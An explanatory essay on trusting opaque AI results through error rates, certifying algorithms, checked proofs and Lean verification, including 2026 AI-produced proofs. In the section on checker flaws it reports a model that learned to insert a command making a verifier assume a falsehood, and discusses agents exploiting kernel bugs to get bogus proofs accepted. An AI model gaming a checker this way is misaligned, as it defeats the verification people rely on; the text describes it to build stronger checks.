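# Trusting AI results without full human understanding: error rates, checked proofs and human review

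## Learned models, proofs and what it means to trust a result

Machine learning models are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They read medical scans and write software, and since 2026 they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century. Often nobody can follow how a model arrived at its answer, and sometimes nobody can follow the answer either. A person who has to act on the answer anyway needs some other reason to trust it. That reason may be only a record of how often the model was right before, or it may be a proof that a much simpler program can check line by line.

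### Rules and examples

The four colour theorem is a good test case because we can imagine using either sort of program to tackle it. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing it to checks on 1,834 graphs (networks of points and lines), which took a computer more than a month. No person could read the whole result. But Appel and Haken knew the program's rule, and at any moment they could in principle have named the graph being checked and the operation being run, as Duede and Davey point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

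Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, on many graphs that four colours can cover and many that they cannot. The network makes no mistakes on graphs it has not seen before. It then labels all 1,834 graphs colourable within a minute or so. This is strong evidence for the theorem but not a proof, because nobody can state what procedure the network applied.

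Training itself is no mystery; students write the code for it in a first course. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes the goal as a search for a function $\hat{f}$ that approximates the true function $f$ behind the data. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to lower a penalty $L$ for bad answers. What it aims to keep small is the expected penalty, or risk, over a population of cases $P$:

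$$R_P(\hat{f}) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(\hat{f}(X), Y)]$$

Here $X$ is an input and $Y$ is its correct answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the risk is the *error rate*, the probability that a model's answer is wrong on a case drawn from a stated population. The error rate is rarely zero, because a function can fit a finite set of examples and still be wrong on other cases.

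The same model can have very different error rates depending on which cases are counted. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. It misses 10 of the tumours and raises 190 false alarms, so 200 answers are wrong and the overall error rate is 2%. The error rate is 10% among the scans that show a tumour. It is about 0.1% among answers of "no tumour" (10 of 9,720) and 68% among answers of "tumour" (190 of 280).

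### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a fixed symbolic language. Each statement either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, and the last one is the theorem. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) credits David Hilbert with a version of this definition from about a century ago that has a single rule: if A and "A implies B" both appear earlier in the list, B may come next.

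A small example needs two axioms of arithmetic and a rule that lets equals replace equals. The axioms are $x + 0 = x$ and $x + s(y) = s(x + y)$, where $s(x)$ is the number after $x$.

1. $2 + 0 = 2$, by the first axiom.
2. $2 + 1 = s(2 + 0) = s(2) = 3$, by the second axiom and line 1.
3. $2 + 2 = s(2 + 1) = s(3) = 4$, by the second axiom and line 2.

A clerk who had never heard of numbers could check these lines by matching symbols, and so can a computer.

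If a proof's axioms are true and every step follows rules that never lead from true statements to a false one, its conclusion must be true. This is the *deductive guarantee*. It holds because the first line is true, and each later line is true whenever all the lines before it are, down to the last. This argument doesn't depend on a population of cases or on how often similar proofs held up, so a conclusion such as "2 + 2 = 4" has no error rate of its own.

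People can still be wrong in thinking that they have a proof. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume granted that the rules of demonstration are infallible but argued that the people who apply them are not, and concluded that all knowledge "degenerates into probability". In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), Viteri and DeDeo distinguish how a proof establishes its claim from how people establish that it has done so. This distinction resolves the apparent contradiction, because error rates apply to people's checking of the proof.

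Checking an ordinary proof leaves considerable room for error. Mathematicians write in prose and skip steps, and Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe minor and major mistakes in the published literature as common. On the standard view, which Weatherall and Wolfson set out and then criticise in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), a prose proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Formalizing a proof and checking it by computer reduces the risk of error but does not eliminate it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) concedes that stray particles can corrupt a computer's memory, but still rates formalized mathematics as orders of magnitude more reliable than traditionally refereed papers.

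Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a computer-checked theorem is something like a laboratory result. In his view, anyone who accepts the four colour theorem relies on an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably output truths, and only experience can support that premise. Tyler Burge disagreed. He argued that a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning does not add a premise about the reliability of memory to the proof, and that a program carrying out the mathematician's own reasoning deserves the same treatment until somebody finds a reason to suspect it. Duede and Davey side with Burge. For a person deciding whether to use the theorem, it matters little who is right, since a malfunction would undermine the result on either account. More usefully, Duede and Davey conclude that if people attach a proof checker they understand to an AI model they don't, the knowledge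 comes from the checker, even if no person could ever read the proof.

### Not knowing how, and not knowing why

A process is *opaque* when people cannot follow how it led from input to output. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone who, at that time, lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey them all. Someone who already knows how an adding circuit works may therefore treat it as a single step. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a trained network. People can inspect all its weights, possibly billions of them, but cannot read them as reasons.

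Not knowing how a model works is different from not knowing why its answer is true, though the two are easily confused. Duede illustrates the difference with a case from knot theory. Researchers trained a network to predict one algebraic property of a knot from its geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the property and the measurements were probably connected. The researchers identified which measurements most affected the predictions, used them to form a conjecture, and eventually arrived at a theorem, which they proved in the ordinary way. Because the proof did not depend on the network, they knew why the theorem was true even though the network was still opaque.

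The four colour theorem is the reverse case, because people fully understand the program but the proof is too long for anyone to take in. Sometimes people understand neither the program nor the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on the prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Maier reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end, but the hypothesis is still proved.

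### Two answers from an opaque model

Suppose a model outputs 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can check this: 83 × 100 is 8,300, and taking away 83 × 3, which is 249, leaves 8,051. The equation would hold just as well if the model had guessed. Finding the factors takes a search and confirming them takes one multiplication, so the factors serve as a *certificate*, something delivered with an answer that lets others check it without trusting whoever produced it. (The multiplication settles the equation and nothing more. Whether 83 and 97 are prime is a further claim, with its own check.)

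Suppose a model outputs "no tumour" for a scan. No short calculation can check that answer. Another radiologist may read the scan differently, and the truth may come out only months later, if the patient falls ill. The doctor has to rely on the model's record, and the model's opacity becomes a problem. Duede argues that in medical diagnosis, a decision maker who cannot explain why the model gave one output rather than another has reasonable grounds to doubt whether the decision is justified. A doctor who could see what the answer depended on might notice that it came from a smudge, or that this patient's anatomy made the usual signs misleading. Such knowledge would add nothing in the case of the factors of 8,051, because anyone can check them by multiplying.

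Understanding how the scan model reaches its results would not guarantee that they are correct, though. A radiologist's reasons are often easy to follow and still wrong. Seeing the model's reasons gives a doctor one more chance to catch a mistake, which is useful when the result can't be checked by calculation.

*Trust* in a model is a judgement that its answers to some class of questions are right often enough for some purpose. *Reliance* is acting on one particular answer as though it were right. A person can rely on a model's answer to 83 × 97 without trusting the model at all. A hospital can trust a scan model in general but decline to rely on its reading of a child's scan if its tests covered only adults.

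Trusting a model does not automatically lead to relying on it, because test performance gives an expected error rate but no assurance about a particular answer, according to *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026). A model that is wrong one time in ten may be too risky to use without checking its answers. *Automation and Validation*, a short essay on checking AI output, points out that the same model could be very valuable to someone who can identify its wrong answers.

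### How small error rates add up

A small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose a task has $N$ steps, each with an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, and the result is right only when every step is right. The chance of success is then $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Failure becomes more likely than success at 69 steps if the error rate is 1% per step, and at 693 steps if it is 0.1%.

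The first release of the Riemann hypothesis proof held about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, by the count that Maier gives. Suppose, contrary to fact, that people had to take each of them on the word of a source with an independent one-in-a-million chance of error. Then

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{819{,}000} \approx e^{-0.819} \approx 0.44$$

and all of them would be right with a probability of about 44%, a little worse than a coin toss. To bring the figure up to 99%, the chance of error per lemma would have to fall to about one in 81 million.

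Independence is a strong assumption that real systems break. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which language models carry out tasks over many steps. The original fault typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, and later steps built on it. *Toward Epistemic Stability* suggests that such clustering can make a flawless result either less or more likely than the formula gives, which seems only partly right. If each step's error rate stays fixed, clustering makes a flawless run more likely, because the same number of errors falls into fewer runs. A flawless run becomes less likely only if an early mistake also raises the error rate of later steps above the assumed one. Without any assumption about dependence, the 44% widens to a range from 18%, if no two errors ever occur in the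 same run, to 99.9999%, if every step fails whenever one does.

Correcting errors as they arise changes the arithmetic. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. For each move the system sampled answers until one of them led every rival by $k$ votes. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right move wins with probability

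$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If $p$ = 99%, for example, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate per move to about one in a million, which leaves only a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The calculation holds only if errors in the votes are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers with warning signs, such as a broken format, that tend to go with shared mistakes.

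Trust in a checked proof does not depend on the error rate of the model that wrote the lemmas, because the checker's small core tests each step against the rules and rejects any lemma that fails. The checker itself could have a flaw, but that is a single doubt about the whole proof rather than a separate chance of error in each of the 819,000 lemmas. People can reduce that doubt by running other checkers on other machines.

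### The order of decisions

Someone who has an answer that nobody fully understands should first find out whether people can check it independently of the model, because if they can, the model's error rate hardly matters. If the answer comes with a proof, they should run the check, make sure that the proved statement is the intended claim, and ask how far to trust the checker itself. If no such check exists, trust has to rest on the error rate. Somebody must measure that rate on cases from a stated population and then judge whether it will hold for the cases where the model is used. Whether or not a check exists, some uses require reasons as well as a correct answer, and people should settle whether theirs does before anyone acts. They must also decide which answers a person should review before those answers take effect, and how to organize the work so that the reviewer catches mistakes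 instead of approving them.

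## Finding out whether an answer can be checked apart from the model that gave it

People can often check an answer without examining the program that produced it. An early program in LEDA, a software library for working with networks, tested whether a network could lie flat on paper without any lines crossing, and it sometimes wrongly answered no. Around 1995, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019), the developers rewrote the library so that every algorithm gave a certificate, or checkable evidence, with its answer. The program then supplied a flat layout of the network with each yes, and a part of the network that could not be laid flat with each no.

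A program that works this way is a *certifying algorithm*. It is paired with a *checker*, a program that accepts or rejects a certificate by fixed rules. The checker receives the question, the answer and the certificate, but no information about how the algorithm found the answer or certificate. If the checker rejects every wrong answer, every answer it accepts is right, even if the algorithm is wrong nine times out of ten.

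A checker is *sound* if it accepts no false answer and *complete* if it rejects no true one. People can trust the answers a checker accepts only if it is sound. A checker that rejects good certificates wastes work, but it doesn't mislead anyone unless people take a rejection as evidence that the answer is false. Completeness still matters, because a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. In *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026), for example, a standard checker rejected every proof that one search program produced through its usual interface. Pandey switched to another search program, whose proofs passed.

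### Kinds of certificate

The factors of 8,051 certify that something exists. It is harder to certify that something does not exist, because there is no object to show. Suppose a program answers that 97 is the largest number that divides both 8,051 and 8,633. Two divisions confirm that 97 divides both. To rule out anything larger, the program adds an equation:

$$14 \times 8{,}633 - 15 \times 8{,}051 = 97$$

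Any number that divides both 8,051 and 8,633 also divides 14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051, which equals 97, so no common divisor can be larger than 97. The extended form of Euclid's algorithm finds the multipliers 14 and 15. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses this algorithm to introduce certifying algorithms.

Many practical problems reduce to *satisfiability*, the question of whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Take three conditions on $x$ and $y$:

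1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$

Setting both variables to true satisfies all three conditions, and this assignment is the certificate. If we add a fourth condition, "not $x$ or not $y$", no assignment works. With two variables, anyone can confirm this by trying all four combinations, but 300 variables have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms.

A search program, or *solver*, can instead write a *proof log*, a list of conclusions that each follow from earlier lines by a simple step. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a log for these four conditions. The first line is that $x$ must be true, because if $x$ were false, condition 1 would make $y$ true and condition 2 would fail. The second line is a contradiction, because with $x$ true, condition 3 makes $y$ true and condition 4 fails. Each line lists the earlier lines it uses, so the checker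 doesn't have to search.

Such logs matter in security, where the reassuring answer is often negative, such as "no attack path exists". The main tracks of the annual competition for satisfiability solvers have required them for several years, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025). *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) describes how the practice is spreading to planning and other kinds of search.

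Showing that an answer is achievable is easier than showing that no better one exists. Suppose a hospital wants to form as many pairs of nurses as it can, and the only permitted pairs are Ann with Ben, Ann with Cal and Ann with Dee. Pairing Ann with Ben shows that the maximum is at least one. To show that it is at most one, a program can supply a list of names that includes someone from every permitted pair. Nobody can be in two pairs, so there can't be more pairs than names on the list, and here the list needs only Ann. LEDA certifies its answers to pairing problems in this way, with an extra rule for groups of odd size.

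When the conditions are linear inequalities, the certificate is a set of multipliers. Suppose $2x + y \le 10$ and $x + 3y \le 15$, and the aim is to maximize $x + y$. The values $x = 3$ and $y = 4$ give 7. Multiplying the first inequality by 2/5 and the second by 1/5, then adding them, gives $x + y \le 7$, so no other values do better. In *Matching in Random-Order Streams via Historical Deletion Bounds* (2026), a numerical search supplied approximate multipliers, which the researchers rounded to exact fractions and repaired. A separate program then tested 996,325 inequalities in exact arithmetic. Standard optimization software can now write certificates too. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that version 10 of SCIP can save its solution, the bounds on the best value and the derivation of those bounds in a file for independent checking.

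In some fields, people still publish only the easier half of a result, a solution that works, without proving that no better one exists. Pandey studied circuits for one component of AES, a standard encryption method. Nine published results since 2001 have reduced the smallest known circuit from 108 logic gates to 88, and the latest record came from work with OpenAI's models. Anyone can test the 88-gate circuit, but nobody knows whether 87 gates would be enough, and simple counting rules out only circuits with fewer than 32. For much smaller circuits, Pandey certified both halves of 121 results, 111 with proof logs and 10 by counting. Checking the logs took 1.9 times as long as finding the answers. Checking can therefore take longer than solving, but it is still worth doing because the checker is much simpler than the solver.

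The most general certificate is a formal proof, which can support any claim that people can state in a formal language. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software for writing and checking statements and proofs in such a language, whether they come from people or AI models. Its *kernel*, a small core, checks every step. Lean also has many tools that search for proofs automatically, but a bug in one of them can't make a false theorem pass a sound kernel. Users can export a proof to an outside checker, as de Moura points out in *Verified Collaboration* (2025).

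### How strong a check has to be

Suppose that 30% of a model's proofs are right, and that a check passes every right proof and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.7f}{0.3 + 0.7f}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 proofs are right and 700 are wrong. A check that passes every right proof and 5% of the wrong ones accepts 300 right proofs and 35 wrong ones, so about 10% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the check passes only a millionth of the wrong proofs, about 2 in a million accepted proofs are wrong.

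A weak check helps much less when the model is weak. If only 10 of 1,000 proofs are right, the check that passes 5% of wrong proofs accepts the 10 right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. With the check that passes one wrong proof in a million, only about 1 in 10,000 accepted proofs is wrong.

If a check sometimes accepts wrong proofs, trust in its results also depends on how many right proofs it rejects. Suppose the 5% check also rejects half of the right proofs. It then accepts 150 right proofs and 35 wrong ones, so the share of accepted proofs that are wrong rises from 10% to 19%. With a perfectly sound check, rejecting right proofs doesn't raise this share, because no wrong proofs are accepted.

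Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass a check. If a model keeps submitting new proofs of a false statement, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. If each proof's chance of passing is one in a million, this takes about 693,000 attempts, which is a lot for a person but may not be for an automated system.

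### Flaws that a search can find

These figures assume that a checker's mistakes are random, but a checker is a program with fixed flaws, so it accepts the same bad certificate every time. A failure rate of one in a million applies to a particular set of wrong certificates, perhaps those that a test program generated at random. A producer that searches for certificates the checker will accept draws from a different set, and once it finds the flaw, it can get a wrong certificate accepted every time.

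LEDA's checker for pairing problems had such a flaw, because it never tested whether the pairs in an answer were permitted. Suppose a program had answered the nurse problem with two pairs, Ann with Ben and Cal with Dee, and had listed Ann and Ben as its names. The checker would have accepted this answer, because there are as many names as pairs and every permitted pair includes Ann. But Cal and Dee are not allowed to work together, and the true maximum is one.

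Abdulaziz and colleagues report that nobody had found an error in LEDA's network algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. Researchers found the flaw in the checker only when they tried to prove the checker correct. LEDA's own algorithm picked its pairs from the network it was given, so it was unlikely to trigger the flaw. A program that tried everything the checker might accept could have found it.

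Philipp found comparable flaws in three proof checkers. One accepted a log whose final line was a contradiction that no earlier line supported. Another, drat-trim, misread numbers with a leading zero (010 became 8) and so accepted a false proof. Pandey had used drat-trim to check all 111 proof logs. Those results are probably safe, but only because solvers don't normally write leading zeros.

An AI system can exploit a flaw in a checker without intending to deceive, because training that rewards accepted proofs tends to make it repeat whatever gets accepted. Philipp cites a research system whose model learned to insert a command that makes the verifier assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. Filters can block known tricks, but a stronger defence is to prove the checker correct or to require two separately written checkers to agree. Philipp did both for most certificate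 formats. However, the checkers were only partly independent, because AI agents wrote all of them and almost all the agents used the same model.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

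Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones had none. Formal proofs are useful because a wrong sign is easy to miss on the page, but a sound kernel will reject a step that depends on it.

The release doesn't measure how much the Lean code helped, however. If 55% of the manuscripts had no code, three withdrawals picked at random would all come from that group about one time in six. But these three shared one error, so they count as one event, and the chance that a single error starts in a manuscript without code is 55%. The result would be unremarkable even if Lean code made no difference.

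OpenAI also did not choose at random which papers got code. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised more formalizations as they became available, so the first batch may have favoured arguments that were easier to formalize or more likely to be right. Some of the code covers only part of its paper. One day is also too short to find most errors. Leech and colleagues count 14 further proofs that needed repairs. To measure the benefit of the code, someone would have to examine papers with and without it equally closely and compare how many main results failed.

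A smaller release two months earlier didn't allow this comparison because every paper had a formal proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each of the ten arguments.

### Software and its specification

A program can also be formally proved correct, but only relative to a *specification*, a precise description of what the program must do. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. For example, the Lean project reports that in 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original, as long as the size limit is large enough.

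This is a strong guarantee, since no amount of testing can cover every possible file. But the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, since a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't guarantee that other zlib software can read the files. The AI's version also passed the library's test suite, which checks only particular cases.

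Larger projects suggest that writing the proofs is no longer the main obstacle. Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety-checking component of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though new proof strategies still needed a person. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle (another proof assistant) and Rust, a programming language. No person reviewed the code or the proofs, but a person did review the specifications, because no tool can establish that a specification means what its users intended. Even published standards had mistakes, including a misplaced parenthesis in a definition.

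The decision maker still has to read the specification, but it is much shorter than the program. It should state what the program must do and under what conditions. *Automation and Validation* describes formally verified collision-avoidance software for drones. The software's guarantee held if two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, conditions that real aircraft don't meet.

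### Proofs about neural networks

People can also prove some facts about a trained network, even though they can't follow its reasoning. The usual example is stability, meaning that no small change to a given input alters the answer. Suppose a tiny network computes the score

$$s = 2\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$$

and answers "stop sign" whenever $s$ is positive. The input is $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and each value may change by up to 0.1. The first term is then at least 1.4 and the second takes away at most 0.4, so the score is at least 1.0. The answer is the same for every input in the range, and there are infinitely many of them.

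Real networks contain vast numbers of these terms, each of which either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which terms do which, the network reduces to linear equations, and multipliers like 2/5 and 1/5 can certify a bound on the output. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) attaches each certificate to the combination of cases in which it holds. The number of combinations can double with every additional term, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

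Testing is a poor substitute for a stability proof, because a network's answer can change abruptly between similar inputs. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* gives an example in which noise too faint to see changes a network's answer from "dog" to "ostrich". But a stability proof establishes only that nearby inputs get the same answer. If the network is wrong about the original scan, it is also wrong about all the nearby scans the proof covers.

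To prove the answer right, someone would have to define, in terms of pixel values, what makes an image show a tumour. Nobody has such a definition, which is largely why people train networks on examples. Galois makes the same point about telling a stop sign from a tree. Proofs can still cover narrower requirements. A developer might prove, for example, that a blood sugar model never predicts that extra insulin will cause a rise. The developer would still have to measure whether the model's predictions are accurate.

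### Proving an AI system safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues go further and propose proving that whole AI systems are safe. People would write a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model, without anyone having to understand the system itself.

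Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second. The world model assumes that the shuttle reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. It covers up to 5 metres while reacting and 12.5 metres while braking, so it stops within 17.5 metres. If its controller provably starts to react whenever an obstacle is 18 metres ahead, the shuttle can't hit a stationary obstacle in the model. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 55 metres to stop, so the proof doesn't rule out a collision.

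Critics object that nobody can verify the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that people lack models good enough to guarantee how a powerful AI system would affect that world. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions about braking, but somebody has to measure the road to find out whether those assumptions are true.

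Supporters reply that the model can allow for a range of possibilities, and the proof then holds as long as the real world stays within that range. The shuttle's designers could assume icy roads throughout and accept a 55-metre gap. They could also have the shuttle measure its own braking and slow down when the measurements fall outside the assumed range.

This is a good answer for the shuttle, because engineers can measure how it brakes and most of what matters happens within a few dozen metres. It is much weaker for an AI system that advises millions of people or writes software that others will run. The harm then depends on what people do next, and nobody knows how to put trustworthy bounds on that. A model broad enough to include everything they might do would probably also include disasters that no proof could rule out.

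## Checking a proof written by a machine

A theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on measurements of the physical world, so once Lean has checked an AI model's proof, people can concentrate on whether it proves the claim they wanted. The same check works on a 17-million-line proof that no person has read, though it takes bigger computers and more care.

### How the kernel tests a proof

Everything in Lean has a *type*. The number 5, for example, has the type ℕ (the natural numbers), which Lean users write as `5 : ℕ`. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object, or *term*, of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. A small theorem and its proof fit on two lines:

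```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Here `A` and `B` are any two statements (`Prop` is the type of statements), `h` is a proof of "A and B", and the conclusion is "B and A". The second line is the proof, which the kernel checks in three steps:

1. The type of `h` is `A ∧ B`, so its right half, `h.right`, has type `B` and its left half, `h.left`, has type `A`.
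2. `And.intro` joins a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of both, in that order. With `h.right` and `h.left` as its inputs, it gives a term of type `B ∧ A`.
3. This is the type that the first line calls for, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If `h.left` had come first, the term would have had type `A ∧ B`, and the kernel would have rejected it. A person might have let it through, since "A and B" and "B and A" are equivalent.

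Implications fit the same scheme. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Hilbert's rule, which gets B from A and "A implies B", is then the same as giving a function an input of the right type. A proof that something holds for every number is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof for that number. The kernel can also calculate, so it accepts 2 + 2 = 4 after computing both sides and getting the same number.

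People and AI models rarely write long terms directly. They write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" that run small search programs to build the terms. Compiling the code runs the tactics and passes the finished terms to the kernel. The kernel checks each term the same way regardless of what produced it, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the model that chose them.

### Buzzard's four questions

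Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned this into a procedure on the blog Xena on November 12, 2026. Before people rely on Lean code from an AI, he argued, they should ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof avoid exploiting a flaw in the kernel?

Only a person can check that the formal statement matches the informal claim, because the informal claim is in ordinary language and no program has a formal version to compare it with. The person reads the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and can ignore the proof. How long this takes depends mostly on how much of what the statement needs is already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. In October 2026 Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according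 to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Experts have already checked those definitions, so if a statement needs no others, the person may have only a line or two to read. But when Buzzard wrote, Mathlib lacked several notions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and a formal statement of it relied on over 10,000 lines of additional code. Someone has to read that code to be sure that a proof of the formal statement would prove the conjecture.

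A computer checks the proof by compiling its code, and a large proof needs a powerful computer. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced an AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. The AI put a proof into Lean, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls, took about 500,000 lines and 20 work-years of human labour.

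Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because Lean code can run other commands while it compiles and could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

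Much of this checking work may be avoidable, since AI models often write more code than a proof needs. The company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and pruning cut the result from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Borrowing a computer from the company whose claim is being tested is also risky, because the company could interfere with the result. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did, but anyone with a lot at stake should want a second run on a machine that the company doesn't control.

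That second run can start from an exported file instead of the source code. Lean can export a compiled proof as a plain file of definitions, statements and terms, with no commands to execute. This file is itself a certificate, so it doesn't matter who compiled the code or on what machine. One person with a large computer can therefore compile the code for everyone else.

**Proving the stated theorem.** Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning, add a convenient axiom, or give a familiar name to a different definition. The Comparator tool checks for all three. According to Lean's instructions, the user supplies a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a solution file that contains the proof. A third file lists the theorem names and the permitted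 axioms. Comparator checks that both files state the same theorem, including its underlying definitions, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. It then runs the kernel.

A person still has to write or read the challenge file and decide which axioms to permit. This is much less work than looking for tricks in the solution, because the challenge can import Mathlib alone and needs no code from the AI.

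**Ruling out a kernel flaw.** Kernels have had bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let Lean mark a bogus proof as checked. The usual defence is to check the same exported proof with several kernels written by different programmers. Lean's list of kernels includes its own, written in C++, as well as nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Comparator can run some of these kernels, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Buzzard recommends its "paranoid" mode. People have to decide how many kernels are enough and whether they differ enough that one mistake is unlikely to affect them all.

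Interest in such checkers grew quickly in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Still, by December 2026 a public collection held 36 checkers for Lean proofs.

Breitner also wanted a checker whose results people could trust without comparing it with other checkers. His first attempt justified each step in set theory, so that every accepted proof would come with a second proof in a simpler system. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then created con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. This proof has to be made only once, and it covers mistakes in the logic as well as in the programming.

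When Buzzard published his questions, nobody had yet answered all of them for many of OpenAI's October manuscripts. Eight days later, people had a much larger proof to ask the same questions about.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For any complex number $s$ with a real part above 1, it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

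and there is exactly one smooth way (in the sense of complex calculus) to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, without a paper. He works at Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before, so outsiders had reason to examine the claim closely. The archive held 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, about seven times the length of Mathlib. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* notes that two of these files contain the whole claim. One states four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7,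 11, 15. The other proves these theorems and the Riemann hypothesis by citing results from the remaining files.

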